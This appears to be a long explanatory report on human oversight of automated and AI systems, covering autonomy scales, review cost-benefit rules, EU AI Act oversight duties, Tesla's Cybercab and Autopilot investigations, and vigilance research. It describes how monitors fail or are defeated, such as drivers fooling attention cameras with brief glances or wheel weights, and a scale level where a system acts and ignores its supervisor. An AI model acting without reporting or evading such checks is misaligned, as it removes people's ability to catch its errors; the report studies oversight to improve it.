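In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish systems that inform from systems that act. A system can move from the first group to the second with no change to its software. For example, the Strategic Defense Initiative, which Bundy opposed, would have connected missile warnings directly to a weapon instead of to a person.

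Suppose a hospital uses an answering system with tools to draft 10,000 prescriptions a week, and 1% of them are wrong. If a doctor and then a pharmacist each catch 90% of the errors that reach them, one of the 100 wrong prescriptions gets through. If the hospital lets the system send prescriptions straight to the pharmacy, ten get through. If the pharmacy then replaces the pharmacist's check with software that misses these errors, all 100 get through. The pharmacy may belong to a different company, which might not know that a doctor no longer checks the prescriptions.

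Tools that send messages or spend money raise the same problem. Reed and colleagues point out that the user of an agent with these tools sets the goal, while the agent chooses how to reach it. The operator therefore has to judge the risk of everything the tools permit, including uses the operator never intended. A tool that can order any drug is more dangerous than one that can only repeat an existing prescription, even if the operator intends to use both only for repeat prescriptions.

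If a language model in a car only explains to a passenger why the car has stopped, it is contained. If it infers from a row of cones that a ramp is closed and sends that to the planning software, it is part of an acting system, because its output changes the steering before anyone could read it. Good results in conversation are poor evidence that it can do this job, where a reply one second late can cause a crash. Reed and colleagues also warn that the exact response of generative AI is unpredictable and can't be reproduced. Developers therefore learn little from one right answer and need to replay a crash scene many times.

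A driverless truck in a closed mine is an acting system and could easily crush someone, but the fence makes it less dangerous to the public. The operator decides who enters, trains them and can keep people on foot away from the haul roads. The workers know about the trucks, although an employee who would lose the job by refusing has agreed only in a limited sense. The risk changes when the fence no longer separates the truck from the public, for instance if the company lets visitors drive their own cars on the haul roads or sends the truck down a public highway to a port. The operator then has to judge it as a public vehicle, even if the truck and its software are the same.

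An operator should go back to the screening questions, and test the new arrangement before using it, whenever one of these things happens:

- Software starts to carry out an output that a person used to read.
- The people who check the output get less time for each case, or lose the power to reject it.
- The system reaches people it did not reach before, such as patients instead of doctors.
- It works much faster, or on many more cases, than it did in the original tests.

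Until those tests are complete, the operator can keep the new function off or require a person to approve each action. Approval is useful only if that person has time to read what they approve.

### Is containment only a matter of degree?

Some people would reject the distinction altogether, because a chatbot's words change what people believe and therefore what they do. On this view, the man who ate bromide carried out the system's output much as a motor carries out a steering command, only more slowly. Professional reviewers may be little better as a check. Reed and colleagues write that a human makes the final decision "in theory at least", but that there is a clear risk that people will stop using their own judgment and rubber-stamp what the AI suggests. If so, containment is just a high catch rate in the harm formula, and there is no obvious point between 0 and 100% at which to draw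 a line.

Persuading people is a much less reliable means of control than sending commands directly to a machine, because a wrong answer affects only some of its readers, whereas a faulty brake command affects every car that executes it. Participants in the Bean trial often failed to adopt a correct suggestion on their screen, so it would be odd to assume that people automatically follow wrong ones. Whether a system is contained in practice still depends on its readers, since the same answer may be harmless to a nurse and dangerous to a frightened parent.

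That reply is weaker for someone who has confided in a chatbot for months. They may be far easier to influence than the people in the trial, who had short conversations about invented illnesses. Chatbots also have so many users that even rare persuasion could affect many people. If one in a thousand of the people who ask ChatGPT about health each day followed a dangerous answer, that would be 40,000 people a day.

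The distinction is still useful as a first step, because anyone can check before launch whether software will carry out a system's output, whereas measuring how often people catch its errors takes a trial with real users. But developers and operators shouldn't use the label as a reason to skip that trial. If doctors accept nearly all of a diagnostic program's wrong recommendations, the program needs the same standard of testing as one that treats patients by itself.

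## Setting the supervision: what developers fix and what users can change

Much of a system's catch rate depends on choices people make before any error occurs. A developer decides whether a car has a brake pedal, a hospital decides whether a pharmacist checks each prescription, and a driver decides whether to switch the software on in fog. Engineers have several scales for describing how much these choices leave to a person. The scales can't show how much supervision is enough, which requires estimating how much harm a check prevents and what it costs.

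### Scales for describing supervision

One of the oldest scales comes from underwater engineering. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how people control undersea vehicles and their robot arms from a distance. A person could guide every movement of an arm, or program it to unscrew a nut, watch it and take over if something went wrong. Sheridan and Verplank listed ten ways to divide a decision between a person and a computer. The table paraphrases the version that later became standard.

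| Level | What the computer does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Chooses one and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses one and acts |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Accepts or rejects it, then acts |
| 5 | Recommends one option and carries it out if the person approves | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Carries out its choice unless the person objects within a limited time | Can veto |
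| 7 | Acts, then always reports what it did | Finds out afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only if asked | Has to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if it decides to | May never find out |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | Nothing |

These numbers don't correspond to the SAE levels for cars. A car at SAE Level 2 steers without waiting for the driver's approval and leaves the driver to correct it, so it is closer to level 6 or 7 on this scale.

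The boundary between levels 5 and 6 matters most for safety because a level 5 system waits when a distracted person ignores it, while a level 6 system goes ahead. Patriot units crossed this boundary when they adopted the automatic mode.

The looser terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" fit roughly onto the same scale. A person is in the loop at levels 1 to 5, on the loop at level 6 and out of the loop at levels 8 to 10. Level 7 could count as on or out of the loop, depending on whether the report arrives early enough for anyone to limit the harm.

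A single number poorly describes a system that automates only some parts of a job. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides the job into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. Epic's sepsis program automatically collects a patient's data and calculates a risk score, but staff decide on the treatment and give it. A robotaxi automates all four stages.

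Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. A nurse who used to look for signs of sepsis now has to judge whether an alert is right, which is a different skill.

### Autonomy as a design choice

People often assume that a more capable system will need less supervision. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers can choose the two separately. They define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to work without its user's involvement. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult the user before every action. Their five levels take their names from the user's role, and their running example is an agent that researches the economic effects of generative AI:

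1. Operator. The user plans the research and does most of it. The agent helps on request or makes suggestions, such as search terms.
2. Collaborator. The user and the agent divide the work. The user can edit the plan or take over the agent's part at any time.
3. Consultant. The agent plans and does the research but regularly asks for the user's preferences and expertise. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over.
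4. Approver. The agent asks only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. The user can list in advance the actions that need approval.
5. Observer. The user can read a log of what the agent does and press an emergency off-switch, and that is all.

The names are easy to misread. "Operator" here means an individual user, not the organisation that runs the system. "Consultant" also means the user, but *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes another scale with a level called "AI as a consultant".

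Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from the range of tools an agent has. A program that can only use a calculator but runs all day with nobody watching has high autonomy and can do very little, while an agent with dozens of tools that keeps asking for feedback has low autonomy and can do a lot. A hospital can therefore make an ordering system safer either by removing its power to order certain drugs or by requiring a doctor's approval for those orders. Removing the power is more reliable because it works even when the doctor is tired.

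Developers can set a system's autonomy separately from its capability only within limits. They can always give a capable system less autonomy than it could handle, but giving a weak system a lot of autonomy is safe only if the task is simple or the possible harm is small. The lower levels of autonomy also aren't available for every task, because nobody could approve each movement of a car's brakes, for example.

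Measuring autonomy is also harder than defining it. *Defining AI Agents* reports that most evaluations of autonomy still rely on tests of capability. Feng and colleagues suggest starting an agent on a set of tasks with no help, adding user involvement until it reaches a chosen success rate, and rating it by the level of help it needed. This would show an operator how much staff time a system requires, but it doesn't fully separate autonomy from capability. An incompetent agent that never asks for help would fail the first round and could be rated less autonomous than a competent agent that also never asks for help, even though the incompetent one is the greater safety concern.

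### Who controls which setting

A level summarizes many separate settings, and different people control them. The table lists the settings that matter most for the systems in the earlier examples.

| Setting | Who usually controls it | Effect on supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Geographic limits | Developer | Keep the system away from places it can't handle |
| Confidence threshold | Developer, sometimes the operator | Determines how many doubtful outputs reach a person |
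| Attention monitoring | Developer | Warns a driver who stops watching the road, and may switch the system off |
| Manual controls | Developer | Determine whether anyone aboard can take over |
| Staffing | Operator | Determines how much time a person has for each case |
| Approval rules | Operator | Determine which outputs need a signature, and whose |
| Speed profile | User, within the developer's limits | Changes how much time and distance remain to correct an error |
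| When to engage the system | User, unless the software refuses | Determines whether the system works inside its operating domain |
| Whether to check a source | User | Determines whether anyone could notice a wrong answer |

The middle column includes the word "usually" because the same kind of setting can be controlled by different people in different systems. Watson's developers set its threshold for answering a quiz clue, but hospitals can choose the score at which Epic's program raises an alarm. One company may control nearly all of a robotaxi's settings, leaving the passenger to choose little more than the destination.

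One person's choice often depends on another's. A user can check a chatbot's source only if the developer designed it to give one. If a hospital lowers its alarm threshold to catch more sepsis, it has to find staff to handle the extra alerts, or each alert will get less attention.

Some settings that seem to concern only comfort also affect safety. Suppose a driver-assistance system offers a cautious profile and a hurried one, and the hurried one drives at 45 mph where the cautious one drives at 40. With the same delay and braking as in the earlier stopping-distance calculation, the car needs about 59 metres to stop instead of 50. The hurried profile saves the driver a few seconds but leaves about 9 metres less in which to correct a mistake.

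A setting that lets a person object is useless if the objection has no effect. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, give the example of a doctor who disputes a diagnostic tool's conclusion. The tool must let the doctor change the result, and the hospital must then act on the new one. An operator can easily test this by entering a correction and following it through to the pharmacy or the operating theatre.

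### A car with no controls

Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi, shows how far a developer can fix supervision in advance. Tesla put it into commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. It has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, and The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that passengers have no way to take control in an emergency. The Next Web reported in *Tesla starts testing its production Cybercab without steering wheel or pedals* (2026) that a safety monitor rode in the passenger seat when Tesla tested the production version in June.

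It isn't clear that the Cybercab is legal. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, several of which assume that there is a driver. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, asked for an exemption for its own vehicle without a steering wheel and received one for up to 5,000 vehicles over two years, according to Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026). Tesla instead certified that the Cybercab meets every standard that applies to it. NHTSA opened an audit on the day the service began. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the audit covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and examines how far Tesla relied on its own decision that some standards didn't apply.

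A week later NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests. In one, it quotes a rule that a foot control must activate the brakes and asks how a car with no pedals complies. In others, it asks whether Tesla attached temporary controls to certify the car and, if so, how it could lawfully remove them. *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal* (Carscoops, 2026) goes through the order in detail. Tesla has answered but marked its entire response confidential, according to a November report, *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026). NHTSA is rewriting the standards on brake pedals and mirrors, among others, but says the existing ones remain in force until it finishes.

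Whether the missing controls make the car more dangerous depends on how often a passenger with a steering wheel would prevent harm. This dispute has little bearing on that, since a car could be very safe or dangerous whether or not it complies with the foot-brake rule.

In a sudden emergency, a passenger could probably almost never prevent a crash by taking the controls. A passenger who is reading has to look up, understand the scene and find the pedals, and by then a crash that develops in two seconds has already happened. A passenger who grabs the wheel in fright could also cause a crash. The Tempe car had a full set of controls and a paid driver, and it still hit and killed the pedestrian.

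In a slower failure, such as when the car drives towards a flooded road or stops on a railway crossing, a passenger may see the danger long before the software detects it and have plenty of time to act. A stop button would help with the flood but not with the railway crossing, where somebody has to move the car. By removing the controls, Tesla has given up the passenger's help, so the software or someone outside the car has to handle all of these cases.

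That will be harder once Tesla no longer runs every car. On 3 December Elon Musk told shareholders that the company would sell "a few" Cybercabs to the public that month, for use only in certain areas, and that the software for private owners was unfinished (Levin, in *Tesla Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says*). Tesla's staff now move stuck cars remotely, and an owner has no way to recover one, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). A private owner makes some of an operator's decisions, such as when to send the car out and whether it is fit to go, but has no staff and no brake pedal, so nobody will do the rest of the operator's job unless Tesla keeps doing it for the cars it sells.

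### When a review is worth its cost

An operator that is deciding whether to have a person check each output can use a simple rule. Add the review when

p × c × s > r

where p, c and s are the error probability, catch rate and average severity from the harm formula, and r is the cost of one review. The left side is the harm that a review prevents on average.

Suppose a program makes an error in 2% of cases, a reviewer catches 60% of the errors, each error does $5,000 of harm and a review costs $20. Then

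0.02 × 0.6 × $5,000 = $60

The review prevents $60 of harm and costs $20, so the operator should add it. It would still be worthwhile if the reviewer caught only 25% of the errors, but not if the reviewer caught less than 20% of them or if the program's error rate fell below about 0.67%.

The operator can use the same rule to decide when to stop adding reviewers. Out of 1,000 cases, the first reviewer leaves 8 errors. A second reviewer who catches 60% of those prevents $24 of harm per case, barely more than the $20 cost. But errors that one person missed are often hard for the next person too. If the second reviewer catches only 40% of them, the benefit falls to $16, and the operator would do better to spend the $20 elsewhere.

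Reviewing only some of the cases may also be better. Suppose the program's confidence figures are useful, and the 200 least confident cases out of 1,000 contain 16 of the 20 errors. Reviewing those 200 costs $4,000 and prevents $48,000 of harm. Reviewing the other 800 would cost $16,000 and prevent only $12,000. The selective policy saves money but lets through two or three more errors than reviewing everything, so an operator might reasonably review every case if the errors could kill someone.

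The rule leaves out mistakes by the reviewer. If the reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of the correct outputs, and each wrong rejection costs $1,000 in delays and repeated tests, that adds about $49 to the cost of every review. Each review then costs $69 and brings $60 of benefit, so it is no longer worth doing.

It also doesn't account for who bears each cost. The hospital spends the $20, but most of the $5,000 loss falls on the patient. A hospital that counts only its own losses will review too little, so s has to include harm to everyone.

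The rule fails completely when harm arrives before a person can respond. Suppose a driverless car has a 1 in 10,000 chance on each trip of an error that does $5 million of harm. With the same 60% catch rate, human monitoring is worth $300 a trip under the rule, far more than its $20 cost. But if the error becomes visible one second before the collision and the monitor needs two or three seconds to respond, the true catch rate is zero and the monitoring has no value.

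Using a catch rate from slow cases for fast ones is a mistake. A better estimate of c is the share of errors that leave enough time for a response, multiplied by the share of those that the reviewer catches. In the first example, if only a quarter of the errors left enough time, c would fall from 0.6 to 0.15. A review would then prevent $15 of harm, less than its $20 cost.

Making the system wait for approval doesn't solve this problem, because a car keeps moving while it waits. Liu and Xu propose that AI should have full authority over routine tasks, work under supervision on moderately risky ones, and only assist a person who makes the final decision on high-risk ones. Leaving the final decision to a person is sensible when choosing a cancer treatment, but it would make automatic emergency braking useless. A person's authority should depend on the time available as well as the stakes.

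If a person can't respond in time, the developer should spend the money on making errors rarer or less severe, for example by adding an automatic check like the one Knight Capital lacked. Sometimes the developer can also give the person more time. If a car slows down whenever it has low confidence in what it detects, a human monitor may have five seconds to respond instead of one, and might then be worth paying for.

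### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law, makes human oversight compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that decide which emergency patients doctors see first. It calls the developer the provider and the operator the deployer. Article 14(3) states that the oversight must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which people use it, and it allows two kinds of measure:

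- Measures that the provider builds into the system before selling it, where this is technically feasible. A stop button is one example, and a warning that a case is outside the system's range is another.
- Measures that the provider identifies before selling the system and the deployer then carries out, such as having a nurse check every patient whom the system rates as non-urgent.

A system may need one kind or both. The provider has to work out the measures in either case, so it can't just tell a hospital to supervise the product carefully. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital that gave the job to a nurse with no power to overrule the system would not meet this requirement.

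This division makes sense because neither side knows enough alone. Reed and colleagues point out that developers know how their models tend to fail but not how people will use them, while the organisations using them know the setting but may not know about the failures. The weakness is that the two sides may never share what they know. Companies keep some of it confidential, and some risks appear only when several companies' products work together. A developer that has never seen a night shift in an emergency department may assign the nurse a check she has no time to do.

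Article 14 also requires that supervisors be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. It sets no minimum error-catch rate or maximum response time. A provider could meet these requirements and still have supervisors who miss most of the errors, so compliance is weak evidence that the oversight works.

Article 2(2) excludes AI systems that are safety components of cars from most of the Act, including Article 14. The EU already has a separate approval system for vehicles, in which an authority must approve a model before the manufacturer can sell it, and lawmakers didn't want the two sets of rules to overlap. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new vehicle rules. The exclusion wouldn't cover a dashboard chatbot that only recommends restaurants,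 because it has no safety function.

Britain also regulates driverless cars separately, through its Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The Act sets up certification for the vehicles and their operators, including what Reed and colleagues describe as effectively a driving test for the vehicle. Testing before launch suits driverless cars because they act too fast for anyone to approve their decisions.

The Act's original timetable applied the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to listed uses such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Providers and deployers should check the current consolidated text of the law before planning around these dates.

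### Should users be able to loosen supervision?

Users often have good reasons to want fewer checks. They know things about the case that the developer didn't, and a check that helps a beginner may only slow down an expert. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) cites research showing that no single arrangement of human involvement suits every setting. A developer who fixes one arrangement for everybody will therefore get it wrong for some users.

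Too many checks can also make people less careful. Feng and colleagues worry that users will stop paying attention and approve whatever an agent proposes. If a system asks for permission 200 times a day and 195 of the requests are trivial, a user who can switch off the trivial ones may check the other five more carefully. People who can't loosen a setting may also bypass it. Some drivers have hung weights on the steering wheel so that the car wrongly detects a hand.

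One reason to lock the settings is that they affect people who have no say in them. A driver who turns off an attention warning gets a more relaxing journey, but pedestrians bear part of the extra risk. Even a driver who weighs the risks and benefits honestly may leave pedestrians out. People are also likely to loosen supervision when they most need it, since drivers find the warnings most annoying when they are tired.

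NHTSA raised this problem with Tesla in 2023, after learning of a hidden setting that let drivers use Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, for long periods without a prompt to put pressure on the steering wheel. In a letter quoted by Teslarati, the regulator warned that more drivers might try to activate the setting now that it was public, which could lead to "greater driver inattention". The letter didn't report any crashes. If such prompts do keep drivers attentive, a setting that removes them defeats their purpose.

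I'd be wrong to treat these arguments as equally strong for every setting.

Developers have the strongest reason to let users change supervision settings when the user bears the risk and any harm would be slow and reversible. For example, someone using a program to sort their own holiday photos can be allowed to switch off every confirmation. Fixing the settings makes most sense when harm could be fast, permanent or fall on strangers, as it could with nearly everything a car does on a public road.

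Tightening and loosening supervision also need different rules. Any user should be able to choose a slower speed profile or ask for more approvals, because a mistake in that direction usually only wastes time. Loosening should require more evidence, and in a workplace the operator is better placed than the individual user to collect it. Suppose the hospital in the review example wants to stop checking repeat prescriptions. The review stops being worthwhile once the error rate falls below about 0.67%. If the hospital thoroughly checks a random sample of 450 repeat prescriptions and finds no errors, it can be about 95% confident that the rate is below that threshold. It could then drop the routine review for those prescriptions only, and check a new sample after each software update.

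Locking users' settings doesn't stop the developer from changing them for a whole fleet overnight. Tesla itself created the setting that worried NHTSA. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A developer that changed the agent's tools or operating environment would have to renew the certificate. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) already uses their five levels to sort companies' internal agents by risk, but a company that classifies its own agents can also reclassify them. An outside certificate would be harder to change quietly, though its value would depend on the test behind it. That test would have to include real supervisors, because if the person always clicks yes, an agent that needs approval is hardly safer than one that acts alone.

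## Whether drivers and expert reviewers can catch errors

A driver supervising a self-driving car and a doctor checking an AI's diagnoses both have to notice rare mistakes among many correct outputs. Experiments since the 1940s suggest that people do this badly.

### Why attention falls and trust grows

In 1943 Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, began to study why Royal Air Force operators were missing German submarines on their airborne radar, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. He designed a deliberately dull test in which people watched a pointer move around a blank clock face for two hours. The pointer moved in small, equal steps but occasionally made a double step, and people responded whenever they saw one. *Performance-linked visual feedback slows response times during a sustained attention task* reports that their attention declined about 30 minutes into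 the watch. In the results Mackworth published in 1948, they missed roughly one double step in six during the first half-hour and one in four during the second. *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* notes that even highly motivated people made mistakes.

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, applied this result to automation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but then leave people the parts the designers couldn't automate, including watching for the machine's failures. Mackworth had shown that nobody can watch well for long. The operator also gets out of practice at the job itself, and has to take over when it is hardest. If the computer decides faster than a person can, or weighs more factors, the operator can't check its reasoning as it goes and can judge only whether the result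 looks acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

Trust also makes errors harder to catch. Suppose a program is wrong in one case in a thousand and a doctor reviews 50 cases a day. She will meet an error about once every 20 working days, and on the other days her careful checking will change nothing. She can reasonably trust the program more after each correct output, but she is then likely to check the next one less carefully.

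Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested this in 1993, in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. Volunteers flew a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers noticed far fewer of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it kept changing. But when watching the gauges was their only task, they noticed nearly all the failures. People therefore seem most likely to miss the errors of a system they trust when something else competes for their attention, such as a phone or the next patient.

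A detection rate can fall because people pay less attention, but *Beyond detection rate* points out that it can also fall because they want more evidence before they respond. Someone who has seen no errors for an hour may notice something odd and dismiss it. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested the effect of rarity by asking volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A rest break may restore attention, but it won't necessarily change what a person expects to see.

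A lower catch rate is not a reason to prefer a less reliable system. If a better program makes a tenth as many errors and the catch rate falls from 60% to 20% as a result, the number of errors that get through still falls by four-fifths. But assuming that the catch rate stayed at 60% would give only half the true number of errors that get through.

### How long a driver needs to take over

Takeover time is the time between a request to take over and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. Bo Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies of it in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019). The mean times averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. A later review, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), gives the same figures. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent or when they had already practised a takeover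 in the same experiment, and slower when they were holding a device.

*Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) used 519 of these mean times and 18 factors that might explain them, including the driver's age and whether the request was a sound, a light or a vibration. Group averages don't show how long the slowest individuals took. In an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton, summarised in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), drivers took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds when there was no emergency. A car at 70 mph travels about 85 metres in 2.72 seconds and about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds.

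Many of these figures come from simulators, and results in real cars can differ substantially. A quick takeover can also be a bad one, because the driver may grab the wheel before understanding the scene.

Applying them to driver assistance raises a bigger problem. The typical experiment starts with an alarm, but a Level 2 system may give none, because software can't warn of a hazard it hasn't detected. The driver then has to notice the hazard unaided, which adds to the time needed to respond.

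### How a car checks that the driver is watching

The older method of monitoring drivers measures torque, the twisting force of their hands on the steering wheel. If the sensor detects no force for a set time, the car shows a warning and then escalates. In the hands-on mode of Ford's BlueCruise, a driver-assistance system, the first warning comes after 15 seconds. The sensor can detect only that something is pulling on the wheel, which could be the hand of a driver reading a text message.

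The newer method uses a camera that faces the driver. Software estimates where the driver's head and eyes are pointing and assigns that direction to a zone, such as the windscreen, the central display or the footwell. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes how this worked in two Ford Mustang Mach-Es that hit stationary vehicles in 2024, killing three people. Ford's BlueCruise system counted a driver as distracted after 5 continuous seconds of looking away from the road. It then displayed a warning, added sounds and vibration, and eventually slowed the car. But a glance at the road as short as 0.2 seconds restarted the timer.

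In San Antonio, Texas, a driver following directions to a charging station hit a stopped car at about 75 mph without braking. He had spent 4 of the last 5 seconds looking at the central display, and his three glances at the road lasted 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The glances were too short for him to recognise a stopped car, but each one restarted the attention timer, so the software classified him as attentive. He had received two alerts in the previous half-minute.

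Even without the restarts, a car at 75 mph covers about 167 metres in those 5 seconds. It needs about 130 metres to stop, assuming the 1.5-second delay and firm braking of the earlier stopping-distance example. A driver who looks up at the first alert could therefore already be too late to stop.

In the other crash, in Philadelphia, the camera recorded the driver facing the windscreen for the last 5 seconds. She was drunk, driving 27 mph over the speed limit and probably looking at her phone. When investigators had a volunteer hold a phone above the steering wheel in a similar car, the software classified him as looking at the road every time.

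The drivers may also not have known that the cruise control would not slow for stationary vehicles when the car was traveling above 65 mph. Ford designed it that way because it worried that cars would brake for signs and bridges, and the owner's manual did not specifically mention the limit. Ford also told the NTSB that it would not expect that generation of emergency braking to respond in such conditions. This left the driver as the only real safeguard against the hazard, even though the car let him take his hands off the wheel.

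Some of these faults have fairly simple fixes. The NTSB recommended that Ford add up short glances over a longer period, which Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, already requires for its top ratings. But a camera still can't measure whether a driver is thinking about the road. Missy Cummings, the critic of brittle software in safety-critical systems, told Fortune (2024) that with your eyes on the road "you can be a million miles away in your head".

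### The Autopilot investigation

NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021, after eleven incidents involving Teslas and stationary emergency vehicles. By the time it closed the case in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). It set aside 489, for instance because another driver was at fault or the data were too poor. The other 467 fell into three groups:

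- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.
- In 145, the car lost grip and left the road, for example in the wet.
- In 111, the driver seems to have switched off the automatic steering by accident, and the car left the road.

Thirteen of the crashes were fatal, and 14 people died.

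According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), investigators worked out how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the frontal crashes. It was visible for at least 5 seconds in 59 of them, at least 10 seconds in 19, and less than 2 seconds in only eight. Yet in 82% of the 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. Most of these drivers had enough time to brake earlier, which suggests inattention rather than slow reactions.

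The drivers had also met Tesla's monitoring requirements at the time. NHTSA's finding shows more clearly than any single crash could that a supervisor can pass every check the developer sets and still not be supervising.

Autopilot's design may have encouraged this. When a driver tried to adjust the steering, the system resisted and then switched its steering off, so a driver who wanted to stay involved had to keep turning the feature back on. The competing systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed by themselves. In the 111 accidental cases, Tesla's cruise control stayed on after the steering switched off, so the car kept its speed and may have seemed to still be driving itself. NHTSA also thought the name "Autopilot" invited too much trust.

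The investigation can't show what share of errors drivers catch, because it looked only at crashes. The same 100 crashes could result if drivers corrected 9,900 of 10,000 dangerous errors or if they corrected none of 100. NHTSA also couldn't calculate a reliable crash rate, because Tesla mostly received automatic reports of crashes in which airbags or similar devices went off, and airbags deploy in only about 18% of police-recorded crashes in the US.

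### The recall and what followed

Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars in December 2023, nearly every one it had built with Autopilot for the American market. It told NHTSA that it did not agree with the agency's analysis but wanted to resolve the case. The remedy was a software update that enlarged the warnings, checked the driver more strictly just after Autopilot came on and near traffic lights and stop signs, and suspended Autopilot for a week if a driver repeatedly ignored warnings. The update also offered a simpler way to switch the system on, so that overriding the steering would also cancel the cruise control.

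NHTSA closed the investigation and opened another the same day into whether the remedy worked, according to its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). The agency had already identified 20 crashes of the same three kinds in updated cars. Its test centre covered the cabin camera and found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024). The simpler switch was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could change the setting while driving.

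Twenty crashes among two million cars can't show whether the update reduced the risk. NHTSA needed to know the miles driven with and without the update, and it requested that data from Tesla. Tesla's first reply is entirely confidential, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024). NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that Tesla had updated 98.8% of the cars by January 2026, but this figure doesn't measure whether drivers were paying attention.

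People have continued to die in crashes with Tesla's driver assistance switched on. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two from October 2025, in Florida and Arizona. In each, a Tesla had stopped in a live freeway lane, another vehicle hit it and the Tesla's driver died. In New Jersey, a Tesla ran a stop sign and killed an 82-year-old man, and Tesla's data confirmed that driver assistance was engaged, as Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, reported. On 18 November 2026 Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported three more cases. (FSD, or Full Self-Driving, is Tesla's more capable driver-assistance system.)

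*Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) found that Tesla had filed nearly 4,000 crash reports, about 85% of the car industry's total, and had blacked out the description of events in almost every one. The article acknowledges that Tesla's customers probably drive more miles with driver-assistance systems than anyone else's, so the total doesn't show that Tesla's systems are worse. The reporting rule also covers any crash within 30 seconds of the system being on, whoever was at fault. *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* (Law360) describes a crash in Texas in which a Tesla hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. Investigators found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down. Without the descriptions, outsiders can't tell whether a reported crash happened that way or because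 the software failed and the driver missed it.

### Do drivers learn to pay attention?

In March 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, rated the safeguards of 14 partial automation systems from many manufacturers. The criteria included how well the systems monitor the driver and whether they can be used with other safety features off. It rated one system acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. That July it reported little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, whereas automatic emergency braking does. Its president, David Harkey, compared partial automation to conveniences such as heated seats.

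Software that is good at keeping a car in its lane and at a safe distance from others should prevent some crashes. The most likely explanation for the IIHS result is that drivers offset this benefit by paying less attention. The NTSB cites several studies of ordinary driving in which people handled their devices more and looked away for longer when using Level 2 systems than when they drove without them. But the IIHS compared cars in everyday use, where it is hard to know which drivers had the system on, so a modest benefit or harm could have gone undetected.

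In September 2024 the IIHS published a study of how drivers respond to attention warnings. Fourteen people drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month, covering more than 12,000 miles with the system on and triggering 3,858 warnings. They learned to respond sooner, usually by nudging the wheel, and fewer of the warnings escalated. They also became more likely to look away or do something else just before and after a warning.

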